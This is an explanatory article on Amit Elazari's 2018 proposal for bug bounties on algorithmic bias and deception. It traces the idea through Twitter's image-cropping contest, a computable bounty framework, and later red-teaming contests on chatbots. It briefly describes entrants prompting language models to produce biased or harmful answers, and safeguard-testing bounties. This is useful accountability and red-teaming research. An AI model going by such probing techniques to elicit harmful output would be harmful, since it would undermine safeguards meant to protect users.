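# Amit Elazari's proposal for bug bounties on algorithmic bias and other AI flaws

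## Elazari's 2018 proposal for an algorithmic bug bounty

An algorithmic bug bounty is a standing offer or contest in which an organisation pays outsiders for reports of bias or deception in its algorithms. Amit Elazari, a legal scholar, proposed it under that name in May 2018 in *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*, a short essay for Vice's technology site, Motherboard. She published the essay as Elazari Bar On. She was then a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley's law school and worked on the contracts under which companies let friendly hackers test their systems.

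The idea combines bug bounties from computer security with audits from the study of algorithms, two practices that had developed mostly separately. Bug bounties gave participants money and legal cover, neither of which audits offered.

### How a security bug bounty works

A bug bounty pays people outside an organisation for telling it about flaws in its software or hardware. Google, the US Department of Defense and Starbucks all use them, as do hundreds of others by the count of the Algorithmic Justice League, a nonprofit that works on harm from algorithms. The routine goes roughly like this:

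1. The company publishes a scope (the systems and kinds of flaw it accepts reports about) and rules for testing.
2. An outsider tests within those rules and sends in a report, with enough detail for the company to reproduce the flaw.
3. Staff at the company, or at a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that manages the program for it, check the report. They discard false alarms and usually pay nothing for a flaw that somebody else has already reported.
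4. The company grades how serious the flaw is, pays accordingly and repairs it.
5. In many programs the finder may publish afterwards, once the company has had time for the repair.

Bounty programs can be designed in different ways. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) sorts them by whether they are open to anyone or only to invited testers, whether they are permanent or run for a few weeks, and when, if ever, participants may disclose their findings. A company can also accept reports without paying for them, an arrangement called a vulnerability disclosure program.

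Rubinovitz collected bug bounty rates from 2018 in *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI*. An average company on HackerOne paid $100 to $1,000 per flaw. Google paid $100 to $31,337 per flaw, and $3 million in total in 2016. Facebook paid at least $500 per flaw, and $880,000 in total in 2017.

A bug bounty can offer researchers legal protection as well as payment. According to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), software vendors and outside security researchers began as antagonists. Bounties let researchers work openly and get paid for it, and gave vendors a head start on repairs. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) stresses that a bounty gives researchers a legal way to report a bug directly to the affected institution when they might otherwise publish or sell it. Many programs include a legal safe harbor, a promise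 that testers who act in good faith and follow the rules will not face legal action.

### Algorithm audits and anti-hacking law

An algorithm audit tests how an algorithm treats people or cases. Some auditors read the code, while others have no access to it and can only vary the inputs and observe the outputs. In *Report from the first AFOG Summer Workshop*, Burrell, Mulligan and Kluttz (2018) list five methods from the scholar Christian Sandvig: reading the code, asking users what they have seen, scraping, using sock puppets, and enlisting a crowd of testers.

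Scraping and sock puppets cause the legal trouble. Scraping means using a program to collect more results than anyone could copy by hand. A sock puppet is an account for an invented user. The auditor opens several that differ in one trait, such as sex or home address, and compares what the platform shows to each.

Auditors use these methods because a single case seldom proves bias. As Burrell and colleagues point out, you know your own salary but typically not those of all your colleagues, so you can't tell from your payslip whether the company underpays women. Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday algorithm auditing*, give the example of the researcher Sweeney, who searched the web for her own name and got advertisements for arrest records. To learn whether this was a pattern, she had to search for many Black-sounding names and compare the results statistically with those for other names.

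Platforms tend to forbid all of this in their terms of service. Facebook's terms at the time prohibited automated collection without permission, false personal information, and more than one personal account. Researchers who break such terms may also face claims under anti-hacking law, in the United States chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits access to computers without authorisation. A company can argue that a person who breaks its terms loses her authorisation, so even a study of who sees which job advertisement could be treated as unauthorised access. Elazari cites a then recent decision of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to show that this legal risk was real.

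*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) warns that anyone who audits without authorisation may face legal consequences in Europe too. The draft of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, required very large platforms to have an independent audit once a year but did not protect auditors whom nobody had appointed.

### The argument of the essay

Elazari's case runs in five steps:

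1. Lawyers and policymakers are busy devising new duties for companies that use algorithms, from antitrust law to tort and anti-discrimination law. Any such duty needs enforcement, and "enforcement means auditing".
2. The people best placed to do the auditing risk legal liability for it. Security researchers face the same murky anti-hacking law and the same kind of threat, such as cease-and-desist letters.
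3. Security researchers mostly got out of this bind without help from a legislature. Companies wrote contracts that invite research and pay for it, and they do not sue the researchers (she adds "generally").
4. Nothing of the kind exists for bias.
5. So somebody should build it: a market for "bias bugs" that runs on legal, reputational and monetary incentives and is open to ordinary users as well as to professional auditors.

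She wants users included because they already notice when something looks unfair or deceptive, and she says they can be "agents of change" by reporting it. To explain why the number of people looking matters, she cites Linus's law, a maxim from open-source programming that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

The argument depends mainly on step 3, which seems historically accurate. Step 5 is weaker because it borrows Linus's law from a setting where reviewers can read the code, whereas an auditor outside Facebook sees only what Facebook shows her. Having more auditors helps because they will try more inputs, but it doesn't let them see more of how the system works.

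Elazari also claims that "only a market solution" could bring crowd-based auditing to the private sector at scale, but she offers little argument for this. Burrell and colleagues give a better reason. Journalists and academics are rewarded for novelty, so they may have little interest in documenting another instance of a well-known kind of unfairness. A bounty could pay for each new instance, provided it doesn't duplicate one already reported.

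Crowds have formed without any market, which counts against her claim. Shen and colleagues describe unpaid users of Yelp, Booking.com and Twitter who found suspicious behaviour during normal use, formed theories about it and tested them together. They like the idea of a bias bounty that offers points and reputation as well as money, but they worry that payment could weaken the motives people already have. They also doubt that a bounty would reach everyday users by itself, because bias bounties rely heavily on participants with technical skill, much as security bounties rely on experienced hackers. They propose that everyday users raise suspicions first and specialists investigate afterwards. Elazari names both groups but doesn't say how they would work together.

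Elazari suggests that the market might start modestly. Companies could begin with programs that pay nothing, modeled on vulnerability disclosure programs, or with private bounties open to "a handful of external researchers". Intermediaries like the existing bug bounty platforms would have to emerge so that small and mid-size businesses could take part, and somebody would have to write standards and best practices. She writes that all this will take years. A private bounty for a handful of people arguably gives up the crowd that was supposed to make the scheme work, though it is probably what a nervous company would agree to as a first stage.

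### Whether the market needs new law

Two of Elazari's statements are in tension. She says security bounties operate "within the current boundaries of the law", with no reform in sight, and much of their appeal as a model is that nobody has to wait for Congress. Yet near the end she writes, "Laws will need to change." If contracts were enough for security, it is unclear why they would not be enough for bias.

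The likeliest answer is that law comes into the scheme at two points, permission and demand.

Anti-hacking law prohibits unauthorised access, and a system's owner can authorise anyone it likes by contract. A company that promises not to take legal action against auditors who follow its rules therefore makes their work on its own systems lawful, without any change to statute.

Companies had less reason to pay for reports of bias than for reports of security flaws. An unreported security flaw may end in a breach that costs far more than the bounty, but Rubinovitz observed in the same summer that a company caught with a biased system suffered only bad press. Elazari imagines a world "where a 'bias bug' is as costly as a massive data breach", and her next sentence is about changing laws. She seems to mean that legislators must make bias expensive, and that companies will then want to hear about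 it early. She doesn't name the laws or say how expensive bias should be.

On this reading Elazari is consistent, but her proposal does less than the essay's opening suggests. The essay begins with auditors who risk liability for examining the dominant platforms. A bounty protects only people who test the systems a company has agreed to include. Anyone who examines a company without a bounty still faces the same legal risk, and the companies with the most to lose from an audit would probably be the last to offer one. Only a change to anti-hacking laws would help these auditors. Elazari calls those laws "outdated" but doesn't propose an amendment.

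Elazari also does not explain how the market she promises would be "free from capture and corporate corruption". In security, the company that buys the reports also writes the contract, and her essay contains no mechanism that would make this different for bias.

### Bias and deception, and not every flaw in AI

Elazari's essay proposes bounties for bias and deception in algorithms. Some later uses of the essay are broader. She also mentions privacy bounties, but as a trend that already existed in 2018 and showed that the security model could be extended.

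Elazari defines neither bias nor deception, but one of her examples suggests what she means by deception. She lists Booking.com among the companies whose algorithms auditors had examined. According to Shen and colleagues, users had found that the site's formula raised the lowest possible hotel score, so a guest who meant to give a very bad rating ended up giving a milder one. Some guests began to game the review form to get the score they had intended. The score misleads everyone who reads it, even though it doesn't discriminate against anyone.

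Others later widened the idea. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI developers try out bounties for safety problems as well as bias. By 2026 the working term had become "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. That covers unfair treatment, but also instructions for weapons and leaks of private data, which Elazari's essay doesn't discuss. It would therefore be a mistake to credit her with proposing bounties on AI flaws in general, or to blame her for what such bounties leave out.

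### The HotSec talk and the planned paper

In August 2018 Elazari (2018) presented *The Algorithmic Bug Bounty* at HotSec, a meeting on new topics in computer security that the association USENIX held in Baltimore. The slides of Elazari's talk are sparse, but they state her aims more compactly than the essay does:

- external auditing at scale, under the heading "Bias Bugs"
- legal safe harbors
- a trained workforce, and educational material to train it with.

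One slide reads "Transparency ≠ Accountability", and another quotes Facebook's terms on automated collection and false or multiple accounts. The safe harbor is notable because the essay had left the legal incentive vague. By August Elazari was using the security lawyers' term for it, which fits her work on bounty contracts, where she had surveyed the terms of existing programs and drafted model language. The workforce aim also goes a little beyond the essay, where she expected the market to "attract and galvanize" a new class of auditors but did not mention teaching them.

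At the end of the essay, Elazari wrote that she was working on a paper with Christo Wilson and Motahhare Eslami, *Beyond Transparency – Fostering Algorithmic Auditing and Research*, which would explore the ideas "in depth". She planned to present a draft in 2018 at PLSC, a conference of privacy law scholars. The paper does not seem to have come out under that title. It might have addressed the questions the essay leaves open (who decides what counts as bias, which laws should change). The proposal consists of a set of slides and an essay that takes a few minutes to read.

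Elazari co-authored a 2019 study led by Eslami. Longpre and colleagues cite it alongside the essay as a call for bug bounties beyond traditional software security, for example on social media platforms. Eslami then worked with Shen on the 2021 study of everyday audits.

Elazari's later work leans towards security. A Tufts University page, *Amit Elazari*, lists two studies of bug bounties that she co-wrote, both about how hackers see the benefits and difficulties of such programs. She returned to the wider subject in public at least once, on 26 April 2022, at a Stanford seminar on how bug bounties might apply to social harms from technology, including harms from algorithms. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center announced it as *Bug Bounties & Bridge-Building* (2022). By then she was director of global cybersecurity policy at Intel and a lecturer at Berkeley. The other speakers were Alex Rice, a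 founder of HackerOne, and Camille François, who had just co-written the Algorithmic Justice League's report on the same question. The announcement suggests that Elazari was still interested in the subject, but it doesn't describe the speakers' positions, so it doesn't show whether her views had changed since 2018.

### Who had the idea first, and who credits whom

Kucenko and colleagues trace the idea of bounties for AI bias to two 2018 articles, Elazari's essay and a post by JB Rubinovitz. The post is dated 1 August 2018, some two to three months after Elazari's essay. Rubinovitz doesn't mention Elazari and thanks only an acquaintance with expertise in security bounties. The two probably arrived at the idea independently, which wouldn't be surprising given how visible security bounties were by then. Someone else may have had the idea earlier than either of them.

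They are rather different proposals. Rubinovitz writes about practicalities that Elazari skips:

- Companies would decide what counts as bias, in line with the values they want to project.
- False reports would pile up and somebody would have to sort them. Rubinovitz has little sympathy here, since these are firms that prioritise content for a living.
- Adoption could be voluntary, or governments could require it, most easily for software they use themselves.
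- The reporting form could sit inside the application or on a company web page, or companies could share an independent marketplace.

Elazari begins with anti-hacking law and protection for testers, neither of which Rubinovitz discusses. The later common name, "bias bounty," matches Rubinovitz's title rather than Elazari's.

In August 2018, soon after Elazari made her proposal, Burrell and colleagues recommended financial incentives for outside reports of unfairness and credited her with suggesting "'bug bounties' for fairness". She was a member of their working group at Berkeley, and they thank her for comments on a draft of another part of the same report. Brundage and colleagues cite Rubinovitz, one of their co-authors, for an earlier exploration of bias bounties. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask AI companies to protect outside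 testers from lawsuits and account suspensions, and they name Elazari's essay among the prior work on algorithmic bug bounties that they build on. Longpre is also the lead author of the 2026 paper that cites her, so those two acknowledgements are not independent.

These citations all come from other researchers, and there is little evidence of companies citing the proposal. When Twitter ran the first publicly known bias bounty in 2021, the Algorithmic Justice League complained, according to Kucenko and colleagues, that the organisers had cited no prior work on how to adapt bug bounties to find bias.

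## Whether bias can be defined, checked and priced as a bug

Elazari's market needs a "bias bug" that a stranger can report and a company can verify and price. That is hard because people disagree about what is harmful and what fairness means, explained Kyra Yee, a research engineer who helped run Twitter's bias bounty in 2021, in Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021). She called security bounties "pretty black-and-white" by comparison, since either you can hack into something or you can't.

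Yee slightly overstates the contrast, because grading the seriousness of a security flaw also takes judgement. With bias, however, people must first judge whether the reported behaviour is a flaw at all. Organisers have asked human judges to score submissions, and researchers have defined "bias" narrowly enough for a computer to score it. Both approaches have worked to some extent, but neither deals well with harm to small groups.

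### Twitter's contest

In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, posted that Twitter's image-cropping tool favoured his white face over a Black colleague's. The tool used a saliency model, which learns from eye-tracking records to predict where people will look first in a picture. Twitter's machine learning ethics team tested the tool and found that it tended to favour women over men and white people over Black people. By May 2021 Twitter had partly withdrawn it.

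The team then opened the model and its code for one week, from 30 July to 6 August 2021, to anyone with a HackerOne account. Each entry had to describe a harm and explain why it mattered. It also had to include code that let others reproduce the result, and a score that the entrant proposed for it. Kucenko and colleagues describe the rubric:

- The type of harm set the starting points. Denigration, stereotyping and under-representation earned more than reputational, psychological or economic harm. Harms from ordinary pictures earned more than harms that required a doctored one.
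- Severity, the number of users affected and likelihood raised the score. So did harm across several "identity axes", such as race and disability together. For doctored pictures, ease of attack replaced likelihood.
- Judges also rewarded a well-argued case, a clear demonstration and creativity.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, said in Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) that writing the rubric was the toughest task. Her team found plenty of research that classified harms but very little that broke them into separate items and put a value on each.

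About 30 entries came in, and the organisers had less than 48 hours to grade them with four outside and in-house judges. Five entries shared $7,000:

- Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won $3,500. He generated realistic faces, varied their features and compared which versions the model preferred. It favoured faces that looked slim, young, light-skinned and stereotypically feminine.
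- HALT AI, a company, won $1,000 for showing that the model sometimes cropped out people with grey hair, dark skin or wheelchairs.
- Roya Pakzad won $500 for showing that it preferred Latin to Arabic script.
- Vincenzo di Cicco won $1,000 for the most innovative entry, on its preference for emoji with lighter skin.
- The prize for the most generalizable entry, also $1,000, went to a demonstration that padding around an image could avoid the crop.

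So outsiders could find and document, within a week, unfair behaviour that the company's own study had missed. Kulynych told The Next Web (*Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic*, 2021) that the contest had not left enough time for rigor. He thought this was good, because harmful software would otherwise stay in use for years while researchers collected proof. His view seems right for a report that only has to start an investigation, but a company that pays by severity needs firmer evidence.

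The scoring was less successful than the findings. The judges disagreed with each other, and members of Twitter's team argued for entries that were not going to win. They ended up adding an "honorable mentions" category for entries that had scored too low but showed something important, so the rubric had evidently left out part of what its writers cared about.

In *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms*, the Algorithmic Justice League's 2022 report, Kenway, François and colleagues examined the contest as a case study. They objected that Twitter did not publish the winners' scores, so others could not see how the rubric worked in practice or build on it. They also wanted the rubric's terms defined and its weights better justified, especially the extra points for harms that affect many people. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a co-author, had raised the same concern about the extra points with Tech Brew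 at the time of the contest. The worst harms often fall on small groups, such as trans people, and the extra points give researchers less reason to look for those harms.

A company with few engineers might reasonably fix the flaws that hurt the most people first. But it could still pay well for a report of harm to a small group and fix the flaw later, so the order of fixes doesn't justify a lower bounty.

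Two of the rubric's criteria also conflicted. People who belong to two marginalised groups can never outnumber either group, so an entry that gained points for crossing identity axes would tend to lose points for the number of people affected. HALT AI won a prize for a finding that included wheelchair users, which suggests that small numbers didn't rule an entry out. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell how many points it lost for them. Participants in a workshop on queer perspectives, which Kucenko and colleagues summarise, also worried that bounties would neglect minorities, and said that people's politics affect how severe they think a harm is.

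Twitter's contest resembles Elazari's proposal, but nothing shows that she inspired it. Chowdhury traced the idea to a visit three years earlier to DEF CON, a hacker conference. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) credits the security field's research and hacker communities with inspiring the contest.

Kulynych had a more basic doubt about the word "bug", because algorithmic harms often come from a system's design rather than a mistake in it. If an algorithm spreads clickbait because clickbait keeps people engaged, the company may see nothing to fix. This matters for the half of Elazari's proposal that deals with deception. Booking.com's review form, which kept hotel scores from falling too low, presumably worked as its designers intended. An outsider can report such a design, but the report is worth nothing unless the company accepts that the design is wrong.

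### A bounty that a computer can judge

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) proposed a bounty without judges. They trace the idea of bias bounties at least as far back as Elazari's essay, but call their own target "a narrow form of technical bias". They look for groups on which a model makes more mistakes than it has to. This suits models whose answers can be marked right or wrong, such as one that predicts from a census record whether somebody has a job.

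The procedure goes like this:

1. A "bias hunter" submits a pair (g, h). The rule g picks out a group of cases, and h is a model that does better on them than the current one.
2. A program tests the pair on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that nobody used to build the models. It measures μ, the group's share of all cases, and Δ, the amount by which h lowers the error rate within the group.
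3. The program multiplies the two and accepts the pair if μΔ is at least 3ε/4. The organiser chooses ε, which sets how small an improvement the bounty can recognise.
4. The new model uses h for the group and the old model for everyone else.

Requiring g stops hunters from cherry-picking a handful of bad cases, and requiring h shows that a better result is possible. A face recognition model will always do worse on blurry pictures, and a hunter shouldn't earn money for pointing that out.

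This changes nothing outside the group. Inside it, the error falls by Δ, so the overall error falls by μΔ, where μ is the group's share of all cases. The overall error can't go below zero, so the improvements can't add up to more than the model's initial error. If the organiser pays in proportion to μΔ, the total payout therefore has a known limit.

As an illustration, suppose an organiser pays $50,000 per unit of error removed, and the model starts with an error of 0.2 (one answer in five is wrong). Payouts can't exceed 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000. With ε = 0.01 the cut-off is 0.0075, and three invented submissions would fare as follows:

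| Group's share (μ) | Fall in group's error (Δ) | μΔ | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | $500 | accepted |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.003 | $150 | rejected |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.0003 | $15 | rejected |

The last row shows the small-group problem again. The hunter's work prevents many errors for a group that makes up one person in a thousand, but she gets nothing, and would get only $15 if the program accepted her submission.

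The price is fairly easy to change. Each accepted fix almost certainly lowers the overall error by at least ε/2, here 0.005, so a model that starts with an error of 0.2 can receive at most 40 fixes. The organiser could pay a flat $250 for each and owe at most $10,000.

The cut-off is harder to change, because it depends on how much data the organiser has. To let the smallest group through, ε would have to drop by a factor of 25, from 0.01 to 0.0004. The amount of held-out data that the proof requires grows as 1/ε³, so the organiser would need 25³, or 15,625, times as many examples. Two of the three powers come from measuring μΔ more precisely. The third comes from the hunters, who learn a little about the held-out data from every acceptance or rejection and could start fitting their entries to it. The organiser can accept up to 2/ε entries, and the proof has to cover every possible pattern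 of acceptances. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that more elaborate techniques would save a factor of √(1/ε), but the organiser would still need far more data.

Even at ε = 0.01, their formula requires about 690 million held-out examples if the organiser wants room for 1,000 submissions and accepts a 5% chance of failure. That figure is for a worst-case guarantee, and their own experiments used only roughly 4,000 to 39,000 held-out census records. Allowing a thousand times as many submissions would raise the requirement by only about two-thirds.

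Groups also overlap, so a fix for one can undo an earlier fix for another. To prevent this, the program tests older versions of the model on each earlier group and restores an older version for any group on which it did clearly better. Even so, the order in which fixes arrive can affect whether they are accepted. In an experiment on employment in New York, the program accepted separate fixes for men and women when the groups came in one order and rejected both in another, although the final error rates were similar. A hunter could lose her payment because of earlier reports about different groups.

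Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge the program's main limit, that it can only find bias that shows up in the data. If the organiser collected data on unrepresentative members of a group, the model may look accurate for that group when it isn't. If the data lack the facts that would predict a group's outcomes well, no hunter can produce a better h. They suggest that if a group's error stays high after many hunters have tried to reduce it, the group probably needs better data.

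Labels can cause the same trouble. If the "right answers" are past hiring decisions that favoured men, a model that repeats the preference counts as accurate. Something similar could have happened with Twitter's cropping model, whose right answers were records of where people had looked. Twitter's staff concluded that the model's biases often came from this training data, according to Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues*. If the people in the held-out records also looked first at young, slim faces, Kulynych could not have submitted a more accurate model, and the finding that won Twitter's first prize would have earned nothing.

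In spring 2022 the researchers tried their bounty on 83 students, working in 36 teams, in a University of Pennsylvania class on ethical algorithm design. To save time, they left out the protection against overfitting and gave each team a notebook that accepted fixes immediately. Nearly all the most successful teams combined their own exploration of the data with automated search, and did better than teams that automated everything. This somewhat supports Elazari's wish to bring in more people, although every student had at least been exposed to programming.

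One of the best teams got 15 fixes accepted and cut the overall error from 28.0% to 16.7%. The first two fixes, one for men and one for women, together covered the whole dataset and produced about 97% of the improvement. So the trial mostly rewarded making the model better for everybody. The other 13 fixes were for more specific groups, such as people over 30 who worked unpaid in a family business. The last group made up 0.09% of cases, and its error fell from 56% to 32%. With ε = 0.01, the full procedure would have rejected all 13 of these fixes.

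### Contests on language models

A chatbot's answers often have no single correct label, so an organiser can't always check them against held-out data. In January 2024 the US Defense Department announced a bias bounty on an open-source chatbot, with the companies ConductorAI and Bugcrowd and the group BiasBounty.AI. ExecutiveGov (2024) reported that the bounty was meant to find unknown risks in large language models.

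The department took its definition of bias from law. Entrants had to make the chatbot favour or discriminate against a protected class, such as race, sex, pregnancy or veteran status, in a realistic but invented military task. They typed into a chat window and pressed a button to report what they found, so they didn't need to code. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings went on to a second round. The winner received $9,000 of the $24,000 prize pool.

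A legal list of protected groups doesn't settle what counts as discrimination against them. The winner, the security professional Keith Hoodlet, described the judging in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias* on his blog, securingdev. He was both grateful to the organisers and furious with them. They had no taxonomy for scoring findings and no clear test of whether an answer was biased. They dismissed some of his reports because the chatbot's answers included words like "may" or "likely", as in one that called women likely to be caretakers in the home. Other reports passed the reproducibility check, but the client then decided they showed no bias. The organisers also changed some rules before the second round. Hoodlet submitted 150 findings in all, including discrimination against pregnant women and a tendency to assume that superior officers were men.

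He is not neutral about his rejected reports, but his account fits what Yee had said about Twitter. The organisers could reproduce an answer and still disagree with him about whether it was biased.

Hoodlet responded by making his tests more like experiments. He held most of a prompt constant, changed one thing and recorded the results. He could get the chatbot to pick the same three people out of five ten times in a row, which he took as clear evidence of bias because chance would very rarely produce it. The repetition is weaker evidence than he thought, since a language model may repeat a choice for reasons unrelated to anyone's sex or name. Changing one trait at a time gives much better evidence. Auditors do the same with sock puppets, and Kulynych did it with generated faces.

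Other organisers avoided the argument about what counts as bias by setting tasks they could score more mechanically. Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit whose founders had run Twitter's contest, offered $16,000 in 2022 for models that labelled artificial faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age. It scored them on accuracy, on how much accuracy differed between categories, and on technical points such as efficient code. Entrants were building a fairer model, whereas Elazari had wanted people to find unfairness in a company's existing one. OECD OPSI published the group's own description of its plans, which mentioned soft commitments for at least two more bounties in 2023. Kucenko and colleagues found no sign of those bounties, or of any announced winners of the first.

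Chowdhury's nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, announced the first of ten planned bounties in 2024, with about $10,000 in prizes and support from Google.org. Beginners looked for gaps in a dataset of chatbot prompts and wrote new ones to draw out harmful answers. Staff graded the new prompts on how many violations they produced and how varied they were. Advanced entrants built a model to predict whether a prompt would cause a violation, and the organisers scored it on held-out data. The beginner track let people without much technical skill take part, but someone still had to decide what counted as a violation. Bias was only one of three themes, alongside factual errors and misleading answers.

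Later rounds moved further away from asking people to report bias. The task in the second was to build models that detect extremist propaganda in images. In the third, run with the Indian Forest Service, some entrants wrote about fairness in choosing tree-planting sites and others built models to choose them.

In January 2025 the Defense Department released results from another exercise with Humane Intelligence, reported in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'* (2025). More than 200 people, including military clinicians and health analysts, tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They produced over 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases, some related to demographics. The department mentioned no prizes, so this may not have been a bounty. It planned to turn the results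 into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools. That use doesn't require a price for each finding, but someone still has to decide which findings count as bias.

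## Whether companies accept such reports, and who controls them

A company that runs its own bounty chooses which systems outsiders may test, which reports qualify and how much it pays. It often also controls what the finder may publish. It could use these powers to keep its most harmful systems out of scope and the most embarrassing findings private, although Elazari promised a market "free from capture and corporate corruption".

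The Algorithmic Justice League would accept company bounties under certain conditions. Other critics want the affected communities to own the bounties. Many AI vendors doubt that bounties suit this kind of flaw.

### The League's conditions

By 2022 several companies had tried bounties or similar programs for problems other than security flaws. The Algorithmic Justice League lists Google and Facebook, which looked for abuse of data, and Rockstar Games, which looked for systematic errors in the algorithm that flags cheating players. Corellium, which makes tools for security testing, looked for mobile software whose privacy protections fell short of the vendor's claims. Such a shortfall is probably close to what Elazari meant by deception.

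Kenway and colleagues studied such programs for the League and interviewed people who run bounties. They concluded that the model could help with algorithmic harm, but only alongside other things:

- Internal capacity. A company needs what the League calls "digestive systems", meaning staff and procedures to rank reports, assess them and act on them.
- Fair pay. The League sees many bounties as a form of outsourcing in which the pay ranges from nothing to uncertain to incomplete. Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens raised a similar worry in *Bounty Everything*, for which they drew on more than 40 interviews with bounty workers and security experts. They warned against relying on vulnerable workers to fix vulnerable systems, according to SIWPS, a Columbia University institute that presented both reports at one event.
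- Protection for adversarial research, which means testing organisations that have not agreed to it.
- Some form of guaranteed public disclosure.

Disclosure is hard to get from platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd because the companies pay them. A company that fears bad press can ask for a program that forbids publication, and can switch platforms if refused. A hacker who dislikes those terms has less leverage because a few platforms dominate the market. The League found that target companies typically get a right of non-disclosure, and that the platforms' business models lead them to favor the companies' interests.

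Twitter was fairly generous in letting entrants publish their findings after a set time without asking for approval. In the May 2026 terms of its security bounty, Anthropic supports the right to publish but asks researchers not to disclose their findings until it confirms in writing that they may. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which researchers could apply to join, tested safeguards against biological misuse and required participants to put all their findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

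Secrecy makes sense when an attacker could use a published flaw before the company repairs it, and even more sense when the flaw concerns biological weapons. The case for secrecy is much weaker for bias. Knowing that a hiring model marks down pregnant women doesn't help anyone break into a system, and it would help job applicants. A company might reasonably ask for a few weeks to check a finding that could be wrong. But if its bias bounty copies the veto over publication used in security bounties, the veto mostly protects the company's reputation.

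### Who should own a bounty

Some people who entered Twitter's contest were disappointed that its rubric missed harms common among queer people. They and other members of the group Queer in AI held a workshop in 2022 to criticise and redesign bias bounties. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes the workshop. Kyra Yee, who had helped run the contest, co-wrote the paper.

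The workshop took place at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Nine teams of about three to five people took part in two three-hour sessions. The six teams that met in person picked AI systems, listed the harms these could do to queer people and worked towards a way of measuring them. The three online teams started from existing lists of harms and tried to fill the gaps. The organisers sorted the teams' notes into four themes:

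- Queer harms. Teams worried about being misrepresented by AI systems, and six of them also discussed the risks of participation. A person who reports a harm she has suffered may out herself by doing so, and anyone who hunts for abusive output has to look at a lot of it.
- Control. Whoever runs the bounty decides which notion of fairness applies. One team asked whether employers should use algorithms in hiring at all, which a bounty on a particular hiring model can't settle.
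- Accountability. Companies have little incentive to look for these harms, because queer users are a small group, audits cost money and a finding may create legal risk.
- Limitations. Entrants need technical knowledge, and finding a bias doesn't remove its cause.

Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties cannot be an effective audit unless communities own them. Their participants imagined a coalition of researchers and affected people with the power to veto an AI system. One team suggested that local youth centres could look after the data while technology companies supplied only the tools.

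This conclusion is more an argument than a finding. Only two of the nine teams discussed ownership and incentives, and the participants were all attending an academic conference, so they were hardly typical users, as Dennler and colleagues acknowledge. One team also called bias bounties "nice ways to open-source" the search for harms, and thought developers would always need a way to catch harms they had not foreseen. The argument is still persuasive regardless of how many teams made it, because a company that writes the rubric can leave out a harm without having to reject a report of it.

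Owning a contest would not give a community access to a company's systems, however. The nonprofits Bias Buccaneers and Humane Intelligence own their contests, and their entrants have mostly worked on datasets that the organisers supplied. Twitter's entrants could test the actual model and code because Twitter chose to release them. To examine a company's live system, a community needs either the company's consent or legal protection for testing without it. A veto would need to be backed by a law or a contract.

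In a conference article that Kucenko and colleagues summarise, Lopez argued that Twitter's contest let the company collect knowledge from many entrants while paying few of them. She thought it also let Twitter claim transparency without giving meaningful access to the tool's inner workings. Kucenko and colleagues class the contest as "open box" because Twitter had released the model. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a person can run a model and read its code without learning why it ranks one face above another.

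Her point about pay is stronger. About 25 of the roughly 30 entries earned nothing. A security bounty normally pays for every valid new flaw, but an entrant in a contest with five prizes can document a real and new harm and still get nothing.

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible use of algorithms, praised the experiment but objected to the choice of system. He called the cropping tool a "relatively unimportant algorithm" that people could already examine, while the algorithms behind Twitter's timeline and targeted advertisements stayed closed. Kenway and colleagues also considered the tool a low-risk choice because its bias was already public knowledge.

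Twitter's contest produced findings that the company's own study had missed, and entrants could publish them. This supports the argument that a limited test by invitation is better than none. The contest had less effect as an example for other companies. Nonprofits and the Defense Department went on to hold contests, but Kucenko and colleagues found no other company that had run a bias bounty on its own AI tool by November 2024. The market research firm Forrester had predicted that in 2022 many major companies would offer bias bounties or something similar.

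### Why vendors exclude bad outputs

AI companies give their own explanation for this reluctance in their disclosure policies, which Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examine in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. The paper's title comes from Google's rules.

A language model's output is probabilistic, so it will sometimes be false or offensive even when the model works as intended. Seven vendors excluded reports on the ground that the behaviour was expected. Five, including Meta, pointed out that staff can't always reproduce a bad answer. Two, including OpenAI, said they could not directly fix such problems. An engineer can correct a faulty line of code, but may only be able to retrain a model or add a filter and hope the behaviour becomes rarer. Eight vendors also wanted a demonstrable impact, often on security. In the vendors' favour, Piao and colleagues compare models to spell-checkers,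 which nobody expects to stop improving the grammar of abusive text.

It is also hard to decide how many bounties to pay for reports of bias. Anthropic, for example, pays one bounty for all the security flaws that share an underlying cause. A thousand biased answers from one model may also share a cause, so paying for each would be wasteful, but often nobody can tell how many causes there are.

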